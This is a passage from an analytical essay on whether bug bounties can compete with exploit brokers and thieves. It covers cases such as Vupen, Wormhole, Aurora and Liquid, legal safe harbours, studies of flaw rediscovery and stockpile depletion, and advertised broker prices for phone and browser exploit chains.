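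Diversion concerns only the finders who would otherwise sell a flaw or use it. They differ in what holds them back:

- Some would sell to a government they trust and to nobody else. They may believe that the exploit will help catch terrorists, in which case the moral cost in the finder's inequality becomes a moral benefit, and the bounty has to be larger to make up for it.
- Some would sell to whoever pays most. Money can move them, as long as the offer arrives before they have committed themselves to a buyer. Vitaliy Toropov, who supplied both bounty programmes and Hacking Team, seems to have been one of them.
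- Some would attack. A gang that already knows how to extort companies and launder the proceeds compares the bounty with everything it expects to take. An amateur who has stumbled on a flaw and is frightened of prison may settle for much less.

A salary doesn't always stop people from selling exploits either. Peter Williams had a senior job at a defence contractor when he sold its exploits to a Russian broker.

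### Vupen's refusal

The best-known refusal of a legal offer came in March 2012. At the Pwn2Own contest, a team from the French exploit firm Vupen broke into Google's Chrome browser and took first prize. The rules let contestants keep part of their method secret, and Vupen did. Google had objected to those rules and was running its own contest at the same conference, offering $60,000 to anyone who broke Chrome and fully explained how. Vupen's chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, told Forbes, "We wouldn't share this with Google for even $1 million." He wanted to keep the method for Vupen's customers, who were governments.

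Two other finders took Google's $60,000 that week, and Google quickly fixed the flaws they had used. One of them, Sergey Glazunov, had been reporting Chrome flaws for some time, so he probably would not have sold to a broker anyway. The firm that supplied Google's attackers did not take the same offer.

Vupen's refusal made commercial sense. A firm with several government customers can sell the same exploit to each of them, and those customers would have little reason to stay if the firm gave its best exploits to the company whose software they wanted to break into. A freelancer with one exploit and no regular customers gives up much less by reporting it.

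Vupen used to tell software makers about flaws for free, before it decided to make money from them. "The software companies had their chance", Bekrar told the German newspaper Die Zeit in 2013, and now it was too late. If his account is fair, Vupen started selling flaws because the makers had long refused to pay, and a much larger sum could not win it back.

At Pwn2Own in 2014, Vupen gave the software makers every exploit it used, with full technical details, and won $400,000. Google, Microsoft, Apple, Adobe and Mozilla issued fixes as a result. This is about as close as the public record comes to showing an exploit seller switch to a legal buyer. But Vupen chose which exploits to bring, and it may have picked ones its customers could spare or ones it expected the makers to find soon anyway. Vupen also benefited from the publicity.

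### Smart contracts as a test

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The program can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out under fixed rules. Someone who finds a serious flaw in one can often take the money within minutes, without having to find a broker, spend months on development or wait for instalments. The sum at stake is public, so outsiders can compare what a finder accepted with what they could have taken.

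Consensys Diligence's *Why Your Web3 Project Needs A Bug Bounty Program* (2023) describes a proposal from Immunefi, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, that a project pay the finder of a flaw a share of the funds at risk, ideally 10% or more. At 10%, the finder of a flaw that could have cost $200 million would earn $20 million. Frei and Artes's argument for paying according to the losses a fix prevents leads to much the same rule, but Moussouris objects to this kind of pricing.

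In the model by Gal-Or and colleagues, the best bounty would rise even faster. If the project would bear the whole loss, the thief would gain the same amount, and effort costs both sides the same, the best bounty rises by a dollar for every extra dollar a thief could take.

Projects pay far less, partly because they can spend only their own treasuries. They have no legal right to spend their users' deposits, as the pseudonymous security researcher samczsun points out in *Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks*. A small project can hold enormous deposits, which increase the risk but not the security budget.

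He also objects that a reward tied to deposits gives finders a reason to wait. If deposits grow by a fraction *g* each month, and *d* is the chance that somebody else reports or exploits the flaw in that month, then keeping quiet for another month pays on average when

(1 + *g*) × (1 − *d*) > 1

When deposits grow by 10% a month, a finder who cares only about the reward should wait unless the monthly chance of losing the flaw is above about 9%. Users remain at risk while the finder waits.

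Projects can discourage finders from delaying reports by capping the reward, since waiting gains them nothing once the reward reaches its maximum. One programme on Immunefi offers 10% of the funds affected, up to $50,000, with a guaranteed minimum of $10,000 expressly to discourage finders from withholding reports. But the reward reaches the cap when only $500,000 is at risk. If the contract held $50 million, the finder would be choosing between a $50,000 reward and stealing $50 million.

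### Two large bounties and a theft

Wormhole, a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains, offered $10 million to a thief and then, within a month, to honest finders of flaws. On 2 February 2022, someone stole about $323 million from the service. Its developers offered the thief $10 million to return the money and give details of the exploit (Fortune, 2022). Accepting would have meant giving up about 97% of the money, and the thief kept it. Wormhole replaced the missing funds, and a year later an English court order helped recover a large part of the stolen funds.

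Later that February Wormhole opened a bounty programme with a top reward of $10 million. On 24 February a finder called satya0x reported a critical flaw, and Wormhole fixed it the same day. It paid the full $10 million, according to The Block's *Wormhole announces $10 million bug bounty payout* (2022).

This payment is weak evidence that a big enough bounty will persuade people not to steal, though it is often cited as proof. Immunefi's *Wormhole Uninitialized Proxy Bugfix Review* shows that the flaw could have locked up users' money but would not have let anyone take it. The contract held $736 million at the time, according to PortSwigger's *Critical security flaw patched on the same day it was submitted*. To profit from the flaw, satya0x would have had to blackmail Wormhole or bet on a fall in prices, both slower and riskier than stealing.

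The case of Aurora, another blockchain service, is a better test. In April 2022 a hacker known as pwning.eth found a flaw that would have let an attacker steal up to $200 million of users' funds. Aurora paid $6 million for the report, according to Blockworks' *$6M Bounty Paid to White Hat Hacker Likely Averts Sizable DeFi Hack*.

The $6 million reward was 3% of the $200 million at risk. Someone who cared only about money, had no fear of punishment and was sure of receiving the bounty would have preferred it to theft only if the chance of getting away with the full $200 million was below 3%. Thieves who exploit such flaws often have better odds than that. Conscience or fear of prison must therefore have mattered a great deal, and pwning.eth might have reported the flaw for much less. The reward may have mattered more beforehand, by making it worth an expert's time to search Aurora's code.

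A bounty of 3% of an attacker's price may not be enough in other markets. Stealing $200 million is a serious crime, and the thief has to hide from the victims, the police and investigators who can follow every transfer on the public ledger. Selling an iPhone exploit to a broker may be legal, and the finder never has to see what the customer does with it. A bounty needs to come closer to the broker's price because law and conscience do less to deter the finder from selling to the broker.

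### Reports against thefts

The very large payments are also unusual. According to Immunefi's *Top Crypto Bounty and Ransom Payments Report*, its programmes paid $52.5 million in 2022, up from $13.4 million the year before, and Wormhole and Aurora accounted for about 30% of the 2022 total. From January 2021 to February 2026, Immunefi recorded $107.3 million in payments for critical flaws. The average payment was $114,355, but the median was $20,000. Lido's *Bug Bounty Program with Immunefi* offers up to $2 million, but by August 2026 it had paid a little over $395,000 for 43 reports, or about $9,200 each.

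The total and the average imply that finders reported about 940 critical flaws to these programmes in just over five years. That is about 180 a year, and plenty of those flaws could have cost users money. Over much the same period thieves carried out 425 known thefts, as Crowdfund Insider's *Immunefi Study Finds Largest Hacks Increase in Value* (2026) reports:

| | 2021 to 2023 | 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
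| Known thefts | 234 | 191 |
| Thefts a year | 78 | about 95 |
| Total stolen | $7.2 billion | $4.67 billion |
| Stolen a year | $2.4 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Median theft | $4.5 million | $2.2 million |

Immunefi thinks the fall in the median theft is partly due to better security, including bounties. That may be right, but thefts became more frequent and the amount stolen each year barely changed. Five thefts accounted for 62% of the money taken in 2024 and 2025. Immunefi also sells bounty programmes, and its figures don't compare theft rates at similar projects with and without bounties, which would be a much better test.

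The share of honest finders also cannot be calculated from these numbers. Several people may report the same flaw, though only the first is paid, and one gang may commit many thefts. Some thieves steal passwords or keys instead of exploiting a flaw in the code. samczsun says attackers have been turning to such methods as contracts have improved.

TRM Labs' *2026's Biggest Hack To Date* (2026) counted 333 thefts between January and early September 2026, already more than in any previous full year, though the $1.73 billion stolen was below the pace of 2025. Two thefts in April, from the platforms Kelp and Drift, made up a third of that total. Groups linked to North Korea were probably behind both, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026). A government that steals to fund itself won't accept a reward of $50,000, or even $10 million, for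 reporting a flaw that would let it steal several hundred million.

Even a well-funded project may struggle to attract the right finders. samczsun argues that few people can find flaws in complex contracts that others have already examined for years, and that those people look elsewhere almost regardless of the reward because they expect to find nothing. He would spend the money on having experts review the code again every year, because a review guarantees their attention and may uncover more than one flaw. His argument is strong for old, well-tested contracts but less persuasive for new ones, where Immunefi's finders do discover critical flaws. Of the programmes that had run for at least a year, 61% had paid for one.

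### Paying after a theft

Cryptocurrency thieves sometimes return most of the money in exchange for keeping a share, typically 10%. The industry calls this share a "white-hat bounty". The name is misleading because a white hat is an ethical hacker, and these thieves negotiate only after stealing the money.

The largest case of 2026 blurred the line between a bounty and theft. On 6 September attackers took about 4,000 bitcoin, worth $320 million, from the Liquid Network, a service built on bitcoin. In a message attached to a transaction, they said they were white hats and would return the money once Blockstream, the company that runs Liquid, fixed the flaw. Blockstream updated the software, and the next day the attackers returned about 3,400 bitcoin. They kept 598.5, then worth $47 million, as a "reward", according to *'White hat' hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft*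 (Greig, 2026).

Blockstream never agreed to that reward. It refused to pay even 10% and called the police, according to CoinLab's *Liquid hackers move 598.5 stolen BTC for the first time* (2026). The attackers still had the coins at the end of November, when they moved them to new addresses. If they would have settled for 10%, or about 400 bitcoin, Blockstream lost roughly 200 more by refusing than it would have by paying.

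Once money has been stolen, a project usually does better by paying the thief to return it. Its users get 90% back instead of nothing, and depositors who would never have approved such a payment in advance will accept it in an emergency. But the next person to find a flaw learns from each payment how much a theft can earn. Suppose a flaw puts $20 million at risk in a project whose largest bounty is $50,000. A finder who reports it gets $50,000, while one who steals the money and negotiates can hope to keep $2 million, perhaps with a promise that the project won't go to the police. That might tempt a finder who would never have kept the whole $20 million.

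Paying after thefts rewards extortion, and a low bounty makes extortion more tempting. A project can narrow the gap between what thieves and reporters receive by offering reporters more, refusing to pay thieves, or both. Refusing is hard to keep up when customers' savings are at stake, and it helps most if thieves know about the policy beforehand.

Threats sometimes recover stolen money when refusing to pay would not. In October 2026 an attacker drained about $3.8 million from Near Intents, a service for swapping cryptocurrencies. The team posted addresses for returning the funds and told the attacker, "We have identified you, sir." The attacker returned all the money the next day with an apology (White, *Near Intents exploited for $3.8 million, recovers all assets*). The team then dropped its investigation, which was in effect a reward. This approach depends on the thief believing they have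 been identified.

During an attack on a cryptocurrency project, an outsider may be able to move the remaining money to safety before the thief takes it. Immunefi lets projects agree to such rescues in advance. The rescuer sends the funds to an account the project controls and can receive up to 60% of the project's maximum reward for a critical flaw. Because the terms are set before the attack, the rescuer doesn't need to hold the money while negotiating a fee.

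The same principle separates a bounty from a ransom in ordinary software. A bounty programme publishes its prices and rules first, and the finder takes only what is needed to prove the flaw. Uber called its 2016 payment to intruders a bounty, but they had already taken its customers' records. In 2022 an American jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing the break-in.

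### Protection from prosecution

A finder who fears arrest may not report a flaw, whatever the reward. Selling to a broker can feel safer, because a report draws the attention of the company with the best grounds for complaint, while a broker wants the matter kept quiet.

The fear has some basis in law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 banned unauthorised access with no exception for good intentions. These laws pose the most risk to finders who test websites and other live services, which run on other people's computers. Looking for flaws in a phone or browser is less risky because finders can usually use their own device, though software licences and copyright law may still cause trouble. Brokers' customers mostly want exploits for phones and browsers, so reforming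 computer-crime law may do more to bring in reports about websites than to take business from brokers.

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the 1986 act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must work only to test, investigate or correct a flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the findings mainly to make the product or others like it safer. Someone who finds a flaw in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research.

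The policy favours reporting over selling, since a finder who breaks into a system to supply a broker would struggle to meet those conditions. But it only guides federal prosecutors. It doesn't bind state or foreign prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it.

Safe harbour gives finders some legal protection, because a company that invites people to test its systems under stated rules has authorised them to do so. The promise covers only the company's own systems and lawsuits the company itself might bring, so a supplier could still sue a finder who follows a flaw into its servers. A finder who breaks the rules can lose both the reward and the legal protection. Wormhole's programme on Immunefi, for instance, forbids testing on the live network or public test networks, so finders have to demonstrate a flaw on a private copy.

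A few countries have written protection for security researchers into law. Since 2023, Belgium has allowed people to look for flaws in Belgian organisations' systems without permission if they mean no harm, do no more than necessary, and promptly tell both the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025, but it covers only researchers who seek no financial gain beyond their normal professional pay. Independent bounty hunters may therefore be unsure whether it applies to them. A law like Portugal's best protects volunteers, who are the people least likely to sell.

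There is little evidence that legal protection changes what finders do. In a study by Akgul and colleagues, only four of the 56 bounty hunters who listed the benefits of bounty programmes mentioned safe harbour, but a larger group ranked it as fairly important. The researchers suggest that hunters hardly notice safe harbour until it is missing. Eight interviewees recalled companies taking legal action against hunters, and one said that safe harbour helped to show that hunters were not criminals.

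Other hunters worried little about the law. They ranked legal threats second from last among their difficulties, and five interviewees did not consider safe harbour essential. One said the law where they lived already protected them, and another said threats were rare. But these hunters report flaws regularly, mostly through platforms that have already settled the legal terms. The survey would miss anyone who had been frightened off by a lawyer's letter or had gone to a broker instead. The answers suggest that safe harbour reassures people who already report flaws, but they don't show whether it would persuade anyone to stop selling flaws.

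### Finders whom programmes cannot pay

Some finders cannot collect a bounty however large it is. Wormhole's programme excludes staff, contractors, auditors and anyone else with inside information. This makes it harder for insiders to plant flaws or save them up. But an auditor who later finds a flaw in code they approved has no financial reason to report it.

Age can be a barrier too. In 2013 PayPal refused to pay a 17-year-old German student for a flaw he found in its website because he was under 18, so he published the flaw instead. After he published it, PayPal said that somebody else had already reported it. Many programmes now pay teenagers who have a parent's consent.

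Sanctions are harder to get around. American companies generally cannot pay people in Iran or North Korea without a government licence, and sanctions on Russian banks have made it difficult to pay finders in Russia. A Russian with Vitaliy Toropov's skills would have more trouble collecting an American bounty today than Toropov did, but could sell to Operation Zero without leaving Russia.

Companies can still accept reports from people they can't pay, and some finders will send them for the credit or out of principle, but those people would have reported anyway. The US Treasury could let companies compete for the rest by licensing bounty payments to finders in sanctioned countries who are not on a sanctions list. Some of the money would probably reach people who also work for their governments. The sums would be small compared with what those governments already spend on hacking, and each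 payment would buy a flaw that the maker could fix.

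## Whether fixing reported flaws disarms attackers

A bounty can hurt attackers even if every exploit seller turns it down, because it can lead makers to fix flaws that attackers already hold. How much this depletion hurts attackers depends on how often bounty hunters find those same flaws and how quickly attackers can replace the ones they lose.

Different people sometimes find the same flaw. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software that much of the web relied on, went unnoticed for years. Then Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other in 2014.

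### How often two people find the same flaw

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, is the most detailed public account of a private stockpile of exploits. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group they call BUSBY, and checked whether anyone else had since made the underlying flaws public. They thought the collection resembled what a sophisticated state might hold.

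In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the stockpile. The figure was 0.87% over ninety days and about 40% over the whole fourteen years. Ablon and Bogart also used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. They estimated that the 127 exploits with suitable records lasted an average of 6.9 years from the day BUSBY found the flaw. A quarter lasted eighteen months or less, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

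The 6.9-year estimate assumes a constant risk of discovery, which means an exploit has a 13.5% chance of being discovered each year. That is more than twice the 5.76% rate, partly because 5.76% is the median of the yearly rates, so years with heavy losses hardly affect it. The yearly figures also seem to include exploits whose status was uncertain and ones that stopped working because the maker had rewritten the code, both of which the survival analysis left out. An attacker planning a stockpile should care about average losses, including those in bad years, so 5.76% is probably too low. But 13.5% may be too high, because some of the exploits of uncertain status were presumably still secret.

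Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public records instead. They took serious flaws in four products and counted how many had been reported by more than one party before the maker published a fix. (After that, finders have little reason to report a flaw.)

| Software | Serious flaws | Flaws with more than one finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
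| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is unreliable because the project's records credit only Mehta with Heartbleed, so they miss its best-known double discovery.

People still quote a higher estimate of 15% to 20% from the study's first version, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported in July 2017. That version relied on unchecked "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database. Herr and Schneier (2017) soon explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that Google's automatic testing system had generated many of the duplicates, and that others were repeat reports from one person. They checked the Chrome records by hand and published the lower figures that October. They also withdrew a claim about how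 many of the flaws known to the NSA other people would find, because nobody outside the agency knows what those flaws are like.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), a newer and much larger study, found slightly lower rates. It used more than 31,000 reports about Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, up to September 2022. In the versions released to the general public, 8.6% of the Chromium flaws and 9.3% of the Firefox flaws were reported by more than one finder. The study included minor flaws, which Herr and colleagues left out.

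### Why the samples give different answers

The studies of public reports measure how often bounty hunters and makers' own staff find the same flaws as one another. These people often use similar tools. Herr and colleagues, for example, counted cases in which Google's testing system and an outsider had found the same Chrome flaw. BUSBY kept flaws that it could turn into working exploits. Some groups that develop exploits told Ablon and Bogart that they never use automatic tools, and that searching by hand helps them find flaws that others miss. A bounty hunter is less likely to find one of those flaws than to repeat another bounty hunter's discovery.

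The two kinds of study also cover different lengths of time. Herr and colleagues could see a second discovery only in the weeks or months before a fix. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of second reports came within a month of the first. Atefi and colleagues also found that repeat reports clustered in the first few days, with a long tail afterward. Multiplying the first month's rate by twelve would therefore give the wrong yearly rate. A flaw that has stayed secret for a year is probably harder to find than a new one, so an attacker's older flaws may be safer than the public figures suggest.

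RAND's approach is better suited to measuring depletion because it tracks whether flaws in a private stockpile become public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objected that this does not show how often a foreign agency secretly finds the same flaw. That is a serious gap for a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret, but it matters less for measuring depletion, since a secret discovery does not lead to a fix.

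RAND's figures overstate what bounties achieve because they include flaws that became public in any way, including through discovery by the maker's own testers. One researcher told Ablon and Bogart, "I have never cursed a bug bounty for foiling my plans." Another team said that outsiders found fewer than one of its flaws a year.

Exploits that BUSBY had bought lasted only 1.4 years on average. There were only a handful, but the difference is large. Freelance sellers may search in the same places as bounty hunters, or they may have sold the same exploit to several customers, which makes discovery more likely. Either way, depletion may hurt agencies that buy exploits more than those that employ good finders.

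Evidence from a known government stockpile is even thinner. Herr and colleagues note that the NSA exploits leaked by the Shadow Brokers used five serious flaws, one of which had already been spotted in use and fixed. They warn against treating this as a 20% rate, since nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock leaked. All these figures also date from before AI tools made duplicate reports common. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, says duplicates now arrive daily (quoted in Willison, 2026).

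### What an attacker loses

An attacker who starts with *N* flaws, loses a fraction *r* of them each year and finds no new ones will have this many left after *t* years:

*N* × (1 − *r*)^*t*

For an attacker with 20 flaws, the estimates imply the following losses (treating the shares from public reports as yearly rates, which is only roughly right):

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Flaws lost in the first year | Time to lose half |
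|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median year | 5.8% | 1.2 | 11.7 years |
| Herr and colleagues, all products | 12.7% | 2.5 | 5.1 years |
| Ablon and Bogart, from life expectancy | 13.5% | 2.7 | 4.8 years |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 4.4 | 2.8 years |

At the withdrawn rate of 15% to 20%, the attacker would lose three or four flaws in the first year.

Losing flaws is expensive, but it does not necessarily keep the attacker out. Suppose an attacker has three independent ways into a system, and each has a 0.2 chance of being closed within a year. There is a 49% chance of losing at least one of them, but the chance of losing all three is only

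0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

At that rate, fixes would leave the attacker without a working exploit about once in 125 years, even if the attacker started each year with three new exploits and replaced none until the next. Ablon and Bogart concluded that an attacker may need only a few spare exploits for a given product.

Defenders have much better odds when the attacker needs an exploit chain, because fixing any one of its flaws breaks it. If each of three flaws has the same 0.2 chance of being fixed within a year, the chain breaks 49% of the time. Modern phones and browsers force attackers to use chains, which makes each bounty report more valuable. Attackers respond by keeping spare flaws, since replacing one that has been fixed can restore the chain. With a spare for every link, the chance that the chain breaks within a year falls to 11.5%.

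An attacker who already has another flaw can replace a lost exploit quickly. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and 71% of its exploits took a month or less. These figures exclude the time spent finding the flaw, which researchers told Ablon and Bogart is generally longer. They also describe software from 2002 to 2016, when there were fewer protections to get around, so they do not contradict the estimate of six to eighteen months that DeSombre Bernsen heard from people in the trade.

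A single report can also deprive an attacker of several flaws at once. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when somebody publishes a flaw, others rush to search the same part of the code for more. Experienced exploit developers are reluctant even to hint at where they have been searching. If all three of the attacker's ways in depend on the same neglected code, the chance of losing them together could be close to 0.2 instead of 0.008, because the losses are not independent.

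### Whether flaws are sparse or dense

Geer's plan to buy every flaw depended on flaws being sparse, and Frei and Rochford's depletion argument does too. RAND's low rediscovery rates don't show whether flaws are sparse or dense. Two people would seldom find the same flaw if there were many to choose from, but as Ablon and Bogart point out, the rates would also be low if flaws were few and very hard to find.

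Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. For flaws, the equivalent calculation is

total flaws ≈ (flaws found by defenders × flaws held by the attacker) / flaws found by both

If defenders have found 300 flaws and one of them is among the attacker's 20, the estimated total is 6,000. If ten of them are, it is 600. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that both sides search in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both sides keep finding the same easy flaws, and too high if bounty hunters rely on automatic tools while the attacker reads code by hand. Nobody knows which error is bigger, so the measured overlaps cannot show whether fixing reported flaws disarms attackers.

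Counting reported flaws does not settle the question either. According to Ablon and Bogart, earlier researchers put the density of reported flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at no more than one per 30,000 lines of code. This figure is weak evidence of how many flaws were unreported.

Judging by the browser data, whether fixing reported flaws disarms attackers seems to depend on how skilled they are. Chromium's public versions had six and a half times as many outside reporters as its development versions, and their flaws stayed open six and a half times as long. Yet the share of flaws with more than one finder was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues infer that finders remove many easy flaws during development, leaving harder ones in the public versions. They describe a limited pool of easy flaws and others that may stay hidden for a long time. The 2015 system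 dynamics model was built on a similar assumption, with much less overlap in discoveries in mature software.

Fixing reported flaws should work best against attackers who depend on easy ones. Someone with ordinary skills may run out of ways into a well-tested browser while an intelligence agency still has plenty.

Bounty hunters could deplete more of the agency's stock of flaws if they looked for the kinds it uses. Atefi and colleagues identified 55 browser flaws that attackers had exploited and compared them with the flaws that outsiders reported. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26% of the reported ones. The Firefox component that attackers exploited most often rarely appeared in outsiders' reports. The comparison is rough because there were so few exploited flaws, but a programme could use a list of them to decide which kinds of flaws to pay more for.

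### Why finds fall over time

If fixes were using up the supply of flaws, finders should report fewer of them as a bounty programme gets older. They do, as Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found in 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Most discoveries came soon after launch, and from then on the rate fell roughly in proportion to

1 / *t*^0.4

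where *t* is the time since the launch. Ten weeks in, a programme would be receiving flaws at about 40% of its rate in the first week, and after a hundred weeks at about 16%.

This decline is slow enough that the total number of discoveries grows in proportion to *t*^0.6 and never levels off. A programme that received 100 flaws in its first year would need a little over two more years to receive the next 100. If a fixed stock of flaws were running out, the total would approach a limit.

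Finders also have reasons to leave a programme before its flaws run out. Maillart and colleagues found that each finder tends to discover a limited number of flaws in a given programme, because people have particular skills and ways of thinking and soon find what those can uncover. Rewards are higher for later flaws, but not by enough to make up for the falling chance of finding another, so finders can expect to earn more by moving to a new programme, where flaws are easier to find. Each additional programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one.

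New people kept finding flaws that their predecessors had missed. Programmes with twice as many finders had slightly more than twice as many discoveries. If few flaws had been left, finders in the larger programmes would have been competing for them and would have found fewer each. This is some evidence that the flaws were not running out, although the programmes with more flaws may have attracted more finders.

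To tell whether the flaws are running out, a maker would have to keep the amount of searching constant. It could pay a new team of experts each year to search the product for a fixed number of weeks, and count the serious flaws they find in code that has not changed. A drop in that count would be much stronger evidence than a drop in bounty reports, which may only show that the finders have gone elsewhere.

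### New code and incomplete fixes

Fixes can shrink the stock of flaws for good only if makers stop adding new ones. Suppose a maker's new code adds *a* flaws a year, and each existing flaw has a chance *f* of being found and fixed in that time. The stock will settle at about

*a* / *f*

With 100 new flaws a year and a 10% chance each year that any given flaw is fixed, the stock of unfixed flaws settles at 1,000. If a bounty doubles the chance to 20%, the stock falls to 500 and stays there as long as people keep searching equally hard. The average flaw then lasts five years instead of ten, which gives attackers less time to find and use it. The maker could also halve the stock by writing code with half as many flaws.

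Rewriting code can also hurt attackers, because it sometimes removes a flaw that nobody has reported. One exploit team told Ablon and Bogart that it liked its exploits to stop working for this reason after about eighteen months, because its customers then needed new ones.

Maillart and colleagues suggest announcing major updates to bounty hunters to recreate the rush that follows a launch. Atefi and colleagues would encourage hunters to spend more time on development versions, as Microsoft did with its bounty for the Internet Explorer preview.

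Makers can also fix a flaw and leave others like it in place. In July 2015 the security company Zimperium disclosed seven flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles media files. An attacker could take over a phone by sending it a specially made message, even if the owner opened nothing. According to Herr and colleagues, the patch for the original flaw left many related ones in place, and several of those were later found by more than one person. Vitaliy Toropov's second Flash exploit survived for the same reason. A maker that looks for variants of each reported flaw could disable several of an attacker's exploits while paying only one bounty.

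### Between the report and the installed fix

An attacker who holds a reported flaw can keep using it until the maker publishes a fix. In the browser data, a fix took an average of 81 days to reach Chromium's public versions and 74 days to reach Firefox's, although makers fixed a fifth of all flaws within five days. Even after the fix is published, the attacker can use the flaw against anyone who has not installed it.

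Slow installation of fixes helps some attackers more than others. Suppose a flaw affects a million computers, and half of those still exposed install the fix each month. After three months, 125,000 remain exposed. A criminal who will rob anybody still has plenty of victims, but a spy who wants to read one careful official's messages can probably no longer use the exploit. Ablon and Bogart note that most attacks use flaws that are already public, and that nearly a million machines were still infected with the Conficker worm six years after a fix came out.

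Publishing a fix can also help attackers who did not know about the flaw. They can compare the old and new versions of the program, see which instructions the maker changed, and work out what was wrong. The public notice that comes with the fix may narrow their search. A bounty that leads to a report and then a fix can therefore lead criminals to a flaw they would never have found.

Some researchers have therefore argued against searching for flaws in order to fix them. Leaving aside the cost of the repair, fixing a flaw does more good than harm when

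*q* > *e* × *u*

Here *q* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find and use the flaw, *e* is the chance that criminals will build an exploit from the published fix, and *u* is the harm they could still do to people who are slow to install it, as a share of the harm from an attack before any fix. If *e* is 50% and *u* is 10%, the fix is worthwhile when *q* is above 5%. Atefi and colleagues point out that the case against fixing depends on hardly anyone finding the same flaw again, which their data contradict. Even at RAND's lower yearly rate, outsiders would find and disclose about 26% of flaws within five years. Nobody knows how many other flaws attackers would find and keep secret, but keeping quiet about a flaw may only postpone the harm to slow installers until somebody else reports it.

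The maker can reduce *u* by installing updates automatically. This is harder for industrial control systems, whose owners may keep old versions because an update would interrupt production. Many cheap connected devices cannot receive updates at all.

Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if it is in a product that its maker no longer maintains. Such products have no one to repair them, although depletion ought to work especially well on them, because nobody is adding new code and every repair would permanently reduce the number of flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest an effort to patch abandoned software that many people still use. A public buyer of last resort could pay for reports on these products, but to disarm attackers it would also have to pay programmers to write the fixes and find a way to get them installed.

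## Whether bounties can compete with state and criminal buyers

In 2016 the broker Zerodium offered more than seven times as much for an iPhone exploit as Apple's new bounty programme did. A leading broker now offers about three times as much as Apple for the most valuable iPhone exploits. The smaller gap gives a finder who can choose between them more reason to choose Apple than in 2016. But spies and criminals also get exploits from people who never face that choice, such as the staff of government contractors.

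### What each side advertises

Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that sells zero-day exploits to institutional clients, publishes a detailed price list dating from 2024, which TrendAI found still online in April 2026. Apple introduced its current rewards in November 2025, and MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) listed the same top reward in August. Google's rewards date from 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*.

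| Target of the exploit chain | Top bounty | Crowdfense's offer | Offer as a multiple of the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by the user | $2 million | $5–7 million | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| iPhone, through the Safari browser | $1 million | $2.5–3.5 million | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Android phone, with no action by the user | $750,000 | $5 million | 6.7 |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $250,000 | $1.5 million | 6 |

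The Android comparison is rough because the two buyers pay for different attacks. Google pays for breaking into the security chip of its own Pixel phones, and it doubles the reward to $1.5 million if the attacker's access is persistent. Crowdfense wants attacks that arrive through WhatsApp or text messaging.

These are all advertised figures, so they don't show that anyone has been paid that much. Crowdfense announced a budget of $30 million, enough to buy four to six iPhone chains at its listed prices. SecurityWeek reported that the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $4 million in March 2025 for a chain against the messaging service Telegram. When Apple announced its $2 million offer, the largest individual rewards it mentioned were $500,000.

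*Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that the security company XBOW received Google's top Chrome reward in October for an exploit chain that XBOW's researchers built in six days with an OpenAI model.

TrendAI puts the brokers' premium for phone exploits much higher, at 20 to 40 times, based on a comparison of Crowdfense's prices with prizes of up to $250,000 at the Pwn2Own hacking contest. Apple's reward is a better comparison for an iPhone chain, because it is eight times the top Pwn2Own prize and finders can claim it all year.

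### Allowing for the extra work

A bounty report usually takes less work than the finished exploit a broker buys, but the difference is smaller for Apple's highest rewards. When Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million, it said it would favour working exploits over theoretical flaws, and chains of exploits over single ones. Finders can prove how far an exploit got by capturing a Target Flag, a marker that Apple builds into its operating systems. Anyone who qualifies for the top reward has therefore done much of the work that a broker would require. They would still have to make the chain reliable on every model, hide its traces and repair it after updates.

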